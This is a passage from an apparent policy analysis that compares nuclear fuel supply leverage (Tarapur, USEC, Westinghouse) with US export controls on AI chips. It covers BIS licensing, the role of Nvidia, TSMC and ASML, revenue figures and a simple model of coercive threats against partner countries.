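Neff and Jacoby distinguish between the price of nuclear fuel and its "sovereign" cost, the political concessions the seller also demands. A seller with no competitors can ask for large concessions, especially once the buyer has built its reactors. A second seller that asks for less limits what the first can get.

India's Tarapur power station, near Bombay, is the clearest example. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States was to supply the station's enriched uranium for thirty years and India was to use no other, according to a summary that the foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, gave to the Parliament of India (1981). India tested a nuclear device in 1974. In 1978 the US Congress required countries to accept international inspection of all their civil nuclear sites before they could receive American nuclear exports. India refused and argued that a 1978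 law could not change a 1963 agreement.

The U.S. Senate held hearings in 1980 on whether to send India another 38 tons of fuel. The administration released two shipments that year, but only one arrived. According to *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982), the record of a debate in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, the Indian government then warned Washington that it would have to end the agreement unless someone found a way to save it. This worried the Americans because they also relied on the agreement for their claim to control what India did with the used fuel.

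In July 1982 American officials proposed that France supply the uranium and that the rest of the agreement stay in force. France accepted India's right to reprocess the used fuel, which Washington had disputed, but it wanted safeguards to continue after 1993. Rao rejected that condition and said India would not change its position even if the arrangement fell through. The first French fuel arrived in May 1983.

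India therefore kept its power station running without opening its other nuclear sites to inspection. The United States had itself proposed France as the substitute supplier, to escape a deadlock that American law had created. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* even argued that France was only acting for the United States, which could still suspend deliveries. But the United States would have needed France's cooperation to do so, and the French government had already taken a softer line on reprocessing.

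India was also unusually hard to coerce by withholding enriched uranium. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi told the Rajya Sabha in 1982 that India's other nuclear power stations all ran on natural uranium, which the country could supply itself. A country that relied on enriched fuel for most of its electricity would have been more vulnerable while it looked for a new seller.

France stopped supplying uranium to Tarapur when the agreement ended in 1993. Some Indian officials saw this as a ploy to make India sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993), but India did not sign. In 2006 Russia agreed to provide a limited amount of fuel under a safety exception to Nuclear Suppliers Group rules (RFE/RL, 2006).

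### USEC and the Russian warheads

The United States later privatized its own enrichment business. In 1992 Congress created a government-owned company, the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), which took over the plants from a government department the next year. The government sold the company to investors in July 1998.

USEC also had a diplomatic task as the only authorised American buyer under a 1993 agreement between Washington and Moscow. Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of bomb-grade uranium from its warheads, and the United States agreed to buy the resulting reactor fuel. The agreement was meant to keep the material away from anyone who might make weapons from it and to bring money to the Russian nuclear industry.

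USEC also competed with the product it had to buy. Each delivery of Russian fuel replaced work that its own plants could have done, leaving them to spread the same fixed costs over less output. Neff reports in *Decision Time for the HEU Deal* that in 1996 Russia offered fuel from 18 tonnes of weapons uranium a year, but USEC refused to take more than 12 because the extra would reduce its profits. After government pressure, it took 13.4 tonnes in 1997.

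The conflict began after officials had set up USEC as a company that would have to make a profit. The government still owned it at that point, so private ownership cannot have caused the conflict. However, politicians still had strong influence over the company. RFE/RL reported that USEC reversed a refusal to buy Russian material only after Senator Pete Domenici threatened to block its privatisation.

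After the sale the government could appoint another buyer, but Neff thought it had little other power over USEC. Late in 1999 the company demanded a $200 million subsidy and threatened to resign from the agreement without it. The administration refused and began interviewing possible replacements, and USEC backed down because the Russian business was valuable. Neff calculates that until 2000 USEC had earned about $30 on each unit of Russian enrichment it resold, although it complained that it was subsidising national security.

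USEC then tried to pay Russia less. In May 2000 it proposed a price based on the average of the previous three years, with a discount. A month later it announced it would close one of its two plants, and in December it filed a trade complaint against Urenco and Eurodif. Both moves pushed up American prices, but under the proposal the price it paid Russia would have risen only slowly. At spring 2001 prices, USEC would have paid Russia about $73 a unit and resold it for about $105.

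The Department of Energy withheld approval for months but relented in January 2001. Neff doubts that officials had understood the effect of the company's plans, because they knew less about the market than it did. By then the Russians had noticed the rising American prices and withheld their own approval. Neff, a committed critic of USEC, feared that a bad bargain would drive them out of the agreement. But the two sides agreed on new terms in 2002, and deliveries continued until Russia had diluted all 500 tonnes in 2013.

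The USEC case shows that a supplier with shareholders may refuse a transaction that its government wants, and may know more about the market than the officials who supervise it. It is an imperfect comparison between private and government ownership, because Washington was using USEC to buy from Russia, not to threaten a customer, and because by the 1990s the company faced foreign competitors that the AEC had not had in the 1960s. USEC later went bankrupt and reorganised as Centrus. Wald, in *Don't Leave Uranium Enrichment to the Private Sector (and Russia)*, points out that only the United States tried to hand enrichment over to private business.

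### Westinghouse against its Korean competitor

Westinghouse has also tried to use US export rules for its own purposes. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. and South Korean Cooperation in the World Nuclear Energy Market* explains that US export controls still apply to South Korea's export reactor because South Korea developed it from an American design that Westinghouse now owns. When South Korea sold four of these reactors to the United Arab Emirates in 2009, Westinghouse joined the project as a subcontractor and obtained the US authorisation to transfer the technology.

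Westinghouse and the Korean companies later competed for orders in Europe. In 2022 Westinghouse sued in a US court, arguing that the Korean companies could not export the design without American permission. The judge dismissed the case in 2023 because only the attorney general could enforce the export rules. The companies settled in January 2025 on confidential terms.

### How much of the contrast with AI survives

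Equipment sales in nuclear power and AI differ only in degree. Westinghouse and General Electric wanted foreign orders just as Nvidia does, and officials considered the two companies' profits when making policy. But Westinghouse needed a public loan to sell a reactor to South Korea, which gave the government leverage over the company as well as the customer. A chip company does not depend on officials for financing if its customers can pay for themselves.

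Owning enrichment plants gives a government kinds of control over fuel supply that export licensing does not. When the Ford administration wanted private companies to build the next plants, it argued in a paper held at the Ford Library that this should bring no new risks, because exports would still require an agreement between governments and a licence. The argument is sound for denying supply, since a government can refuse a licence whoever owns the plant. But licensing does not let the government decide who gets scarce supply, as the AEC did for Egypt and Spain in 1974, or guarantee a delivery that the owner does not want to make.

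But government ownership did not make American promises reliable. The AEC turned customers away in 1974, and Congress overrode the commitment to Tarapur four years later. Partners that buy AI chips face the same risk that American policy will change, and they also depend on the company selling the chips.

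## The export licence: a power to forbid that works through companies

The US government controls foreign sales of AI chips by forbidding companies to export them without a licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licences under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS regulates the companies that make, sell and ship the chips. It owns no chips and has no contract with the foreign buyer, and it relies on these companies to find out where the chips go.

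### From order to delivery

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company orders servers containing 1,000 Nvidia AI chips. The seller first classifies the product. BIS lists AI chips under 3A090 and servers that contain them under 4A090, and it ranks the chips by a score called total processing performance. The seller calculates this score by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip performs each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Since October 2023, chips that score 4,800 or more have been in the most tightly controlled class. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, scores nearly 16,000.

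Next the seller checks who owns the buyer. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), a sale anywhere in the world needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

Malaysian companies without such a parent could generally buy without a licence until November 2026. A new Department of Commerce rule that month, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The department thinks these countries carry an unusual risk of diversion, in which chips sold there end up with someone who could not have bought them openly.

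The seller also has to ask what the chips are for. Under the same rule, a sale to any country needs a licence if the seller knows a data centre will use the chips to provide a large amount of compute to companies from China or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly 760 H100s, so a single order for 1,000 could exceed it.

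The seller then applies for the licence, and Malaysia's government has no part in the application. In the nuclear trade, by contrast, two governments had to sign an agreement before a company could ship anything. BIS passes the application to the departments of Defense, State and Energy, which normally have 30 days to give their views. A 1995 executive order allows 90 days in all, not counting time officials spend waiting for more information. A dispute between departments can go as high as the president.

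Offices outside the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change the rules. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. BIS alone therefore cannot reassure a partner about its chips.

Approval can come with conditions, and the most detailed published ones concern China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal for certain chips bound for China with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of a chip to China to half the number sold for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips.

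The chips for the Malaysian order probably leave TSMC's factory in Taiwan, go to a company that assembles servers, and reach Malaysia without entering the United States. American rules apply on every leg of the trip. The seller must keep its records for five years, and BIS may send an officer to check that the servers are where they should be.

By December 2026 these rules treated America's partners very differently:

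| Buyer's location | Licence needed for advanced AI chips? | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Most NATO members, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, India | No | Buyers with a parent in China or another embargoed country; data centres that will serve such companies on a large scale |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, since 19 November 2026 | Companies with headquarters in the United States, if the seller reports the sale |
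| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Government agencies, the AI companies G42 and Core42 (until 6 April 2027), and eight American companies |
| Countries on BIS's older lists of concern, which have long included Saudi Arabia and Vietnam | Yes | Fewer, and they vary by country |

*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the exempt buyers in the Emirates. In both the Emirates and Malaysia, an American cloud company can therefore bring in chips more easily than most local companies. The host country gets data centres, but the compute in them belongs to companies that are subject to American law.

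The November rule also openly threatens partner governments. In it, the Department of Commerce warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with measures such as import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. This is coercion in the full sense, because a government can avoid the penalty by policing its own companies. Three of the department's four examples use powers over exports, and none of them needs a chip company's consent.

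### Letters to a single company

The 2018 Act also allows BIS to impose a licence requirement privately on one company if an export may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. BIS has done this fairly often, through "is informed" letters, for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), and a public rule often follows.

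In August 2022, for example, Nvidia told investors that it now needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. BIS published its general controls six weeks later. In August 2023 Nvidia disclosed a further licence requirement for some customers outside China, including some in Middle Eastern countries it did not name. Those countries were partners of the United States, and the public learned of the restriction from the company.

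A letter works quickly because it binds the company on receipt. Officials don't have to write a definition that suits a whole industry or deal with every exporter's objections. But a letter saves less time than it would at most agencies, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can publish a final rule without consulting anyone first, as its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) explains. The November rule took effect on the day it was published, and companies then have 60 days to comment.

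Secrecy helps with denial because buyers cannot stock up before the letter arrives. Its value for coercion is less clear. American officials can tell a partner in private why its chips have stopped coming, which lets its leaders give way without public embarrassment. Habib and Lord wanted to give President Park a similar way out in 1975. But other partners learn nothing from a penalty they never hear about. Secrecy may not last long either, because a publicly traded company must tell its shareholders about a serious loss of business.

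The legal basis of the letters also limits their use. In a trade dispute with an ally, BIS would find it hard to argue that chips for the ally's banks contribute to weapons of mass destruction. It could issue a public rule instead, since the Act lets it restrict exports on broader foreign policy grounds. However, officials seem willing to interpret the power behind the letters broadly, since they apparently relied on it for their June 2026 order to the AI developer Anthropic.

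BIS can also hold a published rule in reserve. In September 2025 it extended its controls on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. It suspended the change for a year in November and has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. This kind of threat, which has no equivalent for a promise of supply, is credible because the target can read exactly what will happen and officials need only let the suspension expire.

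### Permission without supply

A licence allows a company to sell but does not oblige it to. Nvidia decides which chips to design, how many to order from TSMC, which customers to serve first and what to charge them. American officials can, on their own authority, threaten to stop a partner's chips, but if they promise the partner chips in return for compliance, they need Nvidia to supply them.

This usually causes no difficulty, because Nvidia wants to sell to anyone who can pay and tends to supply the chips once officials lift a ban. It becomes a problem when customers order more chips than TSMC can make, as they have in 2026. A licence then gives the partner a place in a queue that the company controls. During the enrichment shortage of 1974, the AEC controlled the queue itself.

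Nvidia says it has always supported "first and best access" to leading chips for customers in the United States and allied countries. A partner can take some comfort from that, but it is a statement of company policy without quantities or dates, and it does not specify whether a customer in Japan comes before or after one in California.

BIS has some influence over who gets scarce chips through the conditions it attaches to export licences. To sell to China under the January 2026 policy, a company has to show that it will not take foundry capacity away from American customers. This condition protects only buyers in the United States. BIS could write a similar one for allied countries, but it would work only while the company wanted to sell to China and could get a licence.

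The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closer to a power to supply. It lets the president require an American company to accept an order and fill it ahead of others if the order serves national defence. The Act defines national defence to include military assistance to foreign countries and help with their critical infrastructure. So in principle, a president could make Nvidia supply an ally's defence ministry, or perhaps its electricity grid, before Meta or Microsoft.

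Nvidia could obey such an order and still lack the chips, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, where the Act does not apply. TSMC's plant in Arizona is subject to American law, but it makes only a minority of its advanced chips. Nvidia could instead hand over chips set aside for another customer, who would probably be American and would certainly object. A president might do this once for a close ally in an emergency, but it is hard to imagine one doing it every year for a dozen partners, as long-term fuel contracts required.

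Partners also know how presidents have used the Act in a shortage. In April 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the Trump administration used it to keep protective masks in the United States, and the mask maker 3M said officials had asked the company to stop exporting to Canada. Congress also renews most of the Act for only a few years at a time, so the legal authority for a promise that relies on the Act may expire before the promise does.

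The government could buy chips and pass them on, or buy part of a chip company. In August 2025 it agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in Intel, without a seat on the board. A minority shareholder of this kind cannot direct production to a particular foreign customer, and Intel is not a leading supplier of AI chips.

### Factories under other governments

TSMC and ASML are not American, but American export rules cover much of what they make. BIS applies two tests to products made abroad. Under the first, a product normally comes under US rules if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25 percent. The second, the foreign direct product rule, covers products made with American technology, software or equipment, even if they contain no American parts.

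The second test covers nearly all advanced chips. *A Chip War Made in Germany?* (Germann, Rolf and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can make leading AI chips without American software or equipment, so BIS has in effect been able to ban their shipment to China from anywhere in the world. BIS kept the rule's worldwide reach in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster, even though it formally abandoned an earlier plan for worldwide licensing.

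BIS also makes TSMC check its customers. When an outside designer sends TSMC an advanced chip design to manufacture, TSMC must presume that it is for a controlled AI chip unless the designer has approved status or adequate evidence shows otherwise. The November rule reduced the kinds of evidence TSMC can accept from designers in countries that need a licence. A Taiwanese company therefore screens foreign designers for the US government and risks a penalty if it makes a mistake.

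All of these rules are prohibitions on TSMC. Its main factories remain under Taiwanese law, and Taiwan's government can restrict exports for its own reasons. In September 2025 it briefly restricted exports to South Africa in a dispute over Taiwan's office in Pretoria. If Washington wanted TSMC to make more chips for a particular partner, it would have to persuade the company and probably Taiwan's government too.

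ASML shows how the arrangement works when the other government, in this case the Dutch, has its own licensing system. In 2022 the Biden administration wanted to stop ASML from selling its better deep ultraviolet machines to China. ASML already could not ship its newer generation of machines, EUV, there. *Challenges to Chokepoints* draws on Dylan's interviews with former senior American and Dutch officials about the negotiations.

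The two governments reached an unpublished deal in January 2023, and the Dutch introduced licences for the most advanced of the machines that June. In October BIS went further on its own by setting the permitted share of American content in some less advanced ASML machines at zero, so a single American part brought a machine under US rules if it was going to an advanced Chinese factory. The Dutch adopted matching controls in September 2024, and BIS then left them to license those machines.

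Former officials had little doubt that American pressure made the Netherlands act. One American said that it did so "because the United States was forcing them to", and another described the foreign direct product rule as a "pistol on the table". The United States thus coerced a partner over a chokepoint held by that country's leading company. It threatened to make the decision itself if the Dutch government did not.

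Relying on Dutch licences still had a drawback. In September 2023 the Dutch government issued licences that let ASML continue shipping the controlled machines until January. ASML reportedly shipped 21 machines to China in October and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023. American officials thought the Dutch had promised otherwise, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo raised the matter with ASML's chief executive. The Dutch then revoked some of the licences. According to Dylan, the volume of sales had surprised the Dutch government as well.

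### Does ASML give the Netherlands leverage?

The Dutch had reason to bargain hard, since every advanced chipmaker needs ASML, and some evidence suggests that they did. The American controls of October 2022 hurt US equipment makers such as Lam Research, and the head of BIS publicly called them a "down payment" to show allies that American companies would suffer too. The Dutch also had skilled negotiators and worked closely with ASML.

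Dylan nevertheless concludes that control of ASML gave the Netherlands little leverage by itself. None of the former American officials cited fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back the foreign direct product rule. They held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances, and several later thought they should have pushed harder and sooner. Some also worried that foreign companies would design American parts out of their products, which would have reduced American leverage in the long run.

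ASML depends on American technology. The light source for its EUV machines comes from its subsidiary Cymer in San Diego, it makes the machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, and its equipment depends on chips designed with American software. The Dutch government could have seriously harmed the United States by stopping deliveries, but doing so would probably have ruined ASML. Washington could then have retaliated in other areas, such as finance or defence.

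These interviews are better evidence of what American officials feared than of what the Dutch could have done. Nobody in The Hague made a threat, and officials who faced none may underrate how they would have reacted to one. The dispute was also over sales to China, and a Dutch government defending its own access to AI chips might accept more risk. Still, the case makes it hard to argue that foreign ownership of a chokepoint protects a partner from American pressure.

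German companies were less compliant than this might suggest. Germann and colleagues identified 11 German companies that supply things China cannot easily make, and studied three of them: Siemens, one of four companies that together hold over 95 percent of the market for chip design software; Merck, which makes specialty gases and materials; and the toolmaker SÜSS MicroTec. All three depended heavily on American technology, suppliers or sites, but they still either waited until American officials ordered them to comply or moved operations to reduce their legal exposure.

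Fear of losing Chinese customers does not fully explain this, because China provided only a modest share of revenue at two of the three companies. Japanese and South Korean companies with similar Chinese business often complied early. Germann and colleagues think the difference is Germany's car industry, which is closely linked to the chip suppliers and sells a lot in China. Beijing could therefore punish German carmakers for what a German toolmaker did.

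The study covers only three companies, chosen partly because they publish enough data, so it cannot settle the matter. It does show that legal reach over a company does not ensure its cooperation. American officials can compel a foreign company once they know what it is selling and write an order that covers those sales. Until then, a reluctant company can keep selling, possibly without Washington's knowledge, whereas a government that owned the company would at least have its sales records.

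### Who knows where the chips are?

Nuclear suppliers built a system to account for their product. Under International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards, a plant's operator records each batch of uranium or plutonium by weight, its government reports any changes, and inspectors compare the records with their own measurements. Inspectors also use seals and cameras to detect whether material has moved between visits. If the figures do not match, the operator has to explain the missing material.

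The US government's own knowledge was much less complete. GAO reported in 2011 that American officials had tried in 1993 to trace an estimated 17,500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium exported by the United States, and could confirm the location of only 1,160 kilograms. Because the government owned the plants, it knew where its fuel had first gone, but it depended on foreign governments and international inspectors to learn what happened afterwards.

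Chips should be easier to count than uranium, because each one is individually identifiable and does not turn into something else during use. But no international agency keeps a register of them, and owners generally do not have to report their stocks. BIS learns about a sale from a licence application or from the export declaration that a company files when goods leave the United States. A server shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia before November 2026 might have involved neither. The exemption for American buyers in the five newly controlled countries now includes a reporting duty, which should close part of this gap.

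Commerce ran into the same problem during the 2021 chip shortage, when it wanted to know who was holding stocks of chips. It sent chipmakers a voluntary questionnaire and said it might use the Defense Production Act if they did not answer. TSMC replied but withheld information about individual customers.

Nvidia knows more than BIS, but not everything, because it sells many chips through server makers and distributors. They sell to resellers, who may have the only direct contact with the final user. Under the November rule, the Department of Commerce therefore requires data centres, foundries and chip exporters to check who directly or indirectly owns their customers. But the restriction on data centres depends on what the seller knows when it ships the chips, so a seller has some reason not to ask too many questions. BIS's general regulations treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, though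 BIS still has to prove its case.

By late 2026 chip smuggling had become a political scandal. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, links the scrutiny of Nvidia to reports about chief executive Jensen Huang's ties to a former executive of a company that US authorities are investigating for smuggling chips into China. House Democrats requested records to find out whether officials had mishandled the Megaspeed case, an inquiry into diversion through Singapore (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026). After testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, members of Congress raised further questions about the company's oversight of its exports (Cyprus Mail, *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview*, 2026).

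On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, to help combat possible smuggling. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI compute. The software lets a customer confirm the identity and location of its chips for BIS audits. Martin adds that it is free and open-source and uses cryptography to check that a chip is genuine. Nvidia will continue to inspect some customers' sites after delivery.

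Nvidia can enforce this requirement without a new law because customers want its chips and its approval. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a report that cloud providers in the region must join the monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American reseller with a Malaysian base, told Martin that his company would gladly promise to use the software if that helped its customers get licences. He also worried that the new rules were "vilifying an entire region" and delaying customers who had already passed proper checks.

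Fleet Intelligence is far from a complete accounting system. Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, but the company sells millions a year. The new requirement applies to neoclouds, so a smuggler could avoid it by posing as a manufacturer or a university. Customers also run the software themselves, and one that planned to resell its chips in China would presumably try to avoid installing it. Site inspections could catch such a customer, as they can in the nuclear industry, but Nvidia would be inspecting buyers it wants to sell to again.

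## What foreign sales are worth and how they affect a threat

A company has more reason to fight an export ban when the ban would cost it a lot of money. Company accounts give some idea of the sums, but they mostly record who pays for the chips, and the buyer may not be the user. This makes it hard to estimate how much Nvidia or Microsoft would lose if Washington cut off a particular partner.

### Nvidia's revenue by region

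In the three months to 26 July 2026, the latest period with a regional breakdown, Nvidia (2026) had revenue of $96.2 billion. It divides this by the headquarters of the companies that buy from it directly:

| Direct customer's headquarters | Revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $60.1 billion | 62% |
| Taiwan | $27.0 billion | 28% |
| China, including Hong Kong | $7.9 billion | 8% |
| Everywhere else | $1.3 billion | 1% |

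Nvidia announced in November that its revenue rose to $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October, but it has not yet published the split by region. The company missed the deadline for its full quarterly report because of weaknesses in its financial controls, according to ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026). Dina (2026) adds in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* that the auditor's earlier opinion on those controls no longer holds, so Nvidia's recent figures deserve some caution.

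Buyers in Europe, Japan, South Korea, India and the Gulf almost certainly spent much more than the combined $1.3 billion recorded for them. If a French cloud company orders servers from a manufacturer in Taiwan, the manufacturer buys the chips, so Nvidia records the revenue under Taiwan. Chips for a Microsoft data centre in Sweden count as American revenue. Nvidia warns that the final customer and the shipping address may be outside the country where it records the sale.

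Until late 2025 Nvidia sorted its revenue by billing address, which was misleading in a different way. Many customers handle their invoices in Singapore, so it accounted for 18 percent of revenue in the year to January 2025, although shipments there came to less than 2 percent. The new method raised China's figure for that year from $17.1 billion to the $25.0 billion shown in *Segment Information*, edgar.tools' extract from the later accounts.

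Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for sales to governments and national AI projects, but its accounts have no separate line for them. In August 2025 its finance chief, Colette Kress, said Nvidia expected more than $20 billion from such sales in the year to January 2026, over twice as much as the year before. That would be about 9 percent of Nvidia's total sales that year. The accounts show only $4.3 billion that year from all customers headquartered outside the United States, Taiwan and China. If Kress was right, most of the money for national projects reached Nvidia through companies headquartered in those three places.

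No single partner's national project seems large enough to matter much to Nvidia. One unnamed direct customer accounted for 16 percent of revenue in the July quarter, or about $15 billion. Kress had expected all national projects worldwide to bring in not much more than that in a year.

### China before and after the restrictions

China is the only large market that Washington has closed to Nvidia's best chips, so it provides the best evidence of what a ban costs.

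| Period | State of American controls | Revenue from customers based in China | Share of Nvidia's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | October 2023 rules stop the A800 and H800 chips | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| Year to January 2025 | The slower H20 chip needs no licence | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| February to April 2025 | H20 needs a licence from April | $9.7 billion | 22% |
| May to July 2025 | No H20 sales to China | $4.0 billion | 9% |
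| May to July 2026 | Licences for small amounts of the H200 | $7.9 billion | 8% |

Nvidia kept selling to China under the early controls. After BIS stopped sales of the A100 and H100 there in 2022, Nvidia designed slower versions, the A800 and H800. After BIS stopped those in October 2023, it designed the H20. Revenue from Chinese customers doubled the next year, but grew no faster than the company as a whole.

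The licence requirement of April 2025 hurt more because Nvidia had no weaker chip ready to replace the H20. Its China revenue fell by more than half from one quarter to the next. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips and parts it had in stock or had promised to buy, according to a summary of its accounts (Game Industry Library, 2025). There was little demand elsewhere for a chip that Nvidia had slowed down for China. That summer it sold about $650 million worth to one customer outside China.

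The recovery to $7.9 billion by July 2026 is puzzling, because Nvidia was leaving AI chips for China out of its forecasts. Gaming and car products cannot explain it, since Nvidia's worldwide sales outside its data-centre business came to only $7.2 billion. Customers based in China must therefore have bought some data-centre products. A few of these customers may be manufacturers that build servers for buyers in other countries, and some of the products may be networking equipment, so the figure does not show how much computing power went to China.

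Nvidia kept growing after it lost the Chinese market for AI chips. Its total revenue doubled between the July quarters of 2025 and 2026. In August 2026 Nvidia forecast revenue of $108 billion for the following quarter, including no data-centre compute revenue from China, and its actual revenue was almost $8 billion higher.

### ASML and the hyperscalers

ASML depends on China more than Nvidia does. China's share of its machine sales jumped in 2023, rose again to about two-fifths in 2024, and fell to about a third in 2025. ASML sorts these sales by delivery address, which is a better guide to where customers use the product than Nvidia's method. But some of the machines in China are in factories owned by South Korean or Taiwanese companies.

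One cause of the jump in 2023 was the rush to buy before Dutch controls took effect. Another was that customers in other countries had postponed deliveries, which freed machines for Chinese orders that ASML had been too busy to fill. A ban in 2021 would have cost ASML less than one in 2023, because other customers were then waiting for every machine.

The hyperscalers earn much of their revenue abroad. Microsoft made nearly half of its $282 billion in revenue outside the United States in the year to June 2025. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also makes about half of its revenue abroad, and Amazon about a third, though much of Amazon's comes from online shopping. None of the three reports what it earns from cloud services in each partner country. Microsoft counts some sales to multinational companies as American because it cannot practically work out where the revenue came from.

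### A model of the threat

A simple model can show when revenue of this kind weakens a threat. Suppose Washington stops a company from selling to one partner. The company's loss is:

L = m(R − r) + F

R is the revenue the ban blocks, r is the part the company recovers by selling the same chips to someone else, and m is the profit margin on the sales. F is the profit the company loses on later sales because the partner has turned to a rival.

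The partner has to decide whether to give in. It would lose D if the chips stopped coming, and doing what Washington asks would cost it C. It also has to guess p, the chance that Washington would really carry out the threat. It gives in if:

pD > C

A company with more to lose will lobby harder against a ban. A partner that expects the lobbying to succeed will lower its estimate of p, so a high L can make the threat less credible. How far p falls depends on how much officials listen to the company, and if they ignore it, L has no effect on p.

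The following numbers are invented. They describe the same order and the same demand in two different years.

| | Spare chips | Shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked revenue, R | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Resold to others, r | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| Margin, m | 75% | 75% |
| Future profit lost, F | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| **Company's loss, L** | **$9 billion** | **$3 billion** |
| Partner's estimate of a cut-off, p | 0.3 | 0.6 |
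| Partner's loss, D | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected loss from refusing, pD | $6 billion | $12 billion |
| Cost of giving in, C | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| **Partner's decision** | **Refuses** | **Gives in** |

In the year with spare chips, the company finds other buyers for only a fifth of the order, so it has good reason to fight the ban. During the shortage, customers further back in the queue buy the whole order at the same price, so the company loses nothing immediately and risks only future sales. The partner gives in once p exceeds C/D, which is 0.4. The outcome therefore depends on the values of p, which are guesses about how a partner would interpret the company's position.

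The 2026 market looks more like the second column. Nvidia reported supply constraints in August, and it grew quickly without selling many AI chips to China. This is evidence that a company's foreign revenue does not always prevent its government from restricting sales.

However, a shortage also weakens the promise that a partner will get its chips if it complies. Let q be the chance that the partner goes without them even after giving in. It then gains by complying only if:

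(p − q)D > C

With the shortage figures and q at 0.1, the left side is $10 billion, so the partner still gives in. If q is 0.3, the left side falls to $6 billion and the partner refuses. A long queue at Nvidia can therefore cancel the leverage gained from the shortage, unless officials can move a cooperative partner up the queue, as the AEC could with enriched uranium.

The margin in the model also assumes that the company saves the cost of making the chips it cannot sell. Nvidia could not save this cost on the H20 because it had already made or ordered the chips. Its commitments to spend on supplies and manufacturing capacity are now far larger. They rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). If demand weakened, Nvidia would still have to pay for much of this.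 In the first column, a company that saved nothing would lose $11 billion instead of $9 billion. This spending should end the shortage, but it would also give Nvidia more reason to oppose a ban afterwards.

The loss of future sales, F, depends on how many suppliers the ban covers. If Washington stopped only Nvidia, the partner could buy from AMD or rent Google's chips, and might never return to Nvidia. If Washington stopped all American designers, the partner's main alternative would be Huawei, and F would be small for as long as Huawei had few chips to export.

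### A more general theory of economic threats

The advantage of threatening with several suppliers at once is central to *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), the best-known formal model of this kind of power. Its model features a "hegemon", a country that can coordinate threats across many commercial relationships. A buyer can cheat a supplier by taking goods without paying. If suppliers act separately, the buyer loses only the one it cheated. The hegemon can arrange for all of them to drop the buyer together, so a buyer that cheats loses much more.

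This arrangement benefits honest buyers as well. Suppliers accept larger orders from buyers they trust, which raises those buyers' profits. The hegemon can then demand something in return, such as money, a political concession or an end to trade with a rival. A buyer will agree as long as the deal leaves it no worse off. Clayton and colleagues call the largest demand a buyer would accept the hegemon's "micro-power". A sector adds to this power if its products are widely used, valuable to the buyer and hard to replace, which describes AI chips fairly well.

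In Clayton and colleagues' basic model, a buyer that refuses the deal returns to its old position. In the simpler model above, a buyer that refuses risks losing the chips. Clayton and colleagues include that kind of threat in an extension. In both models, the buyer chooses to comply after weighing the costs.

The main difference is over credibility. Clayton and colleagues assume that the hegemon can coordinate its companies and that targets know exactly what will follow if they cheat. They also assume that the punished buyer is too small for its exclusion to affect prices or total sales, so suppliers lose very little business. In the simpler model's terms, p is 1 and L is close to zero. Neither assumption is safe for a partner that buys $10 billion of chips a year.

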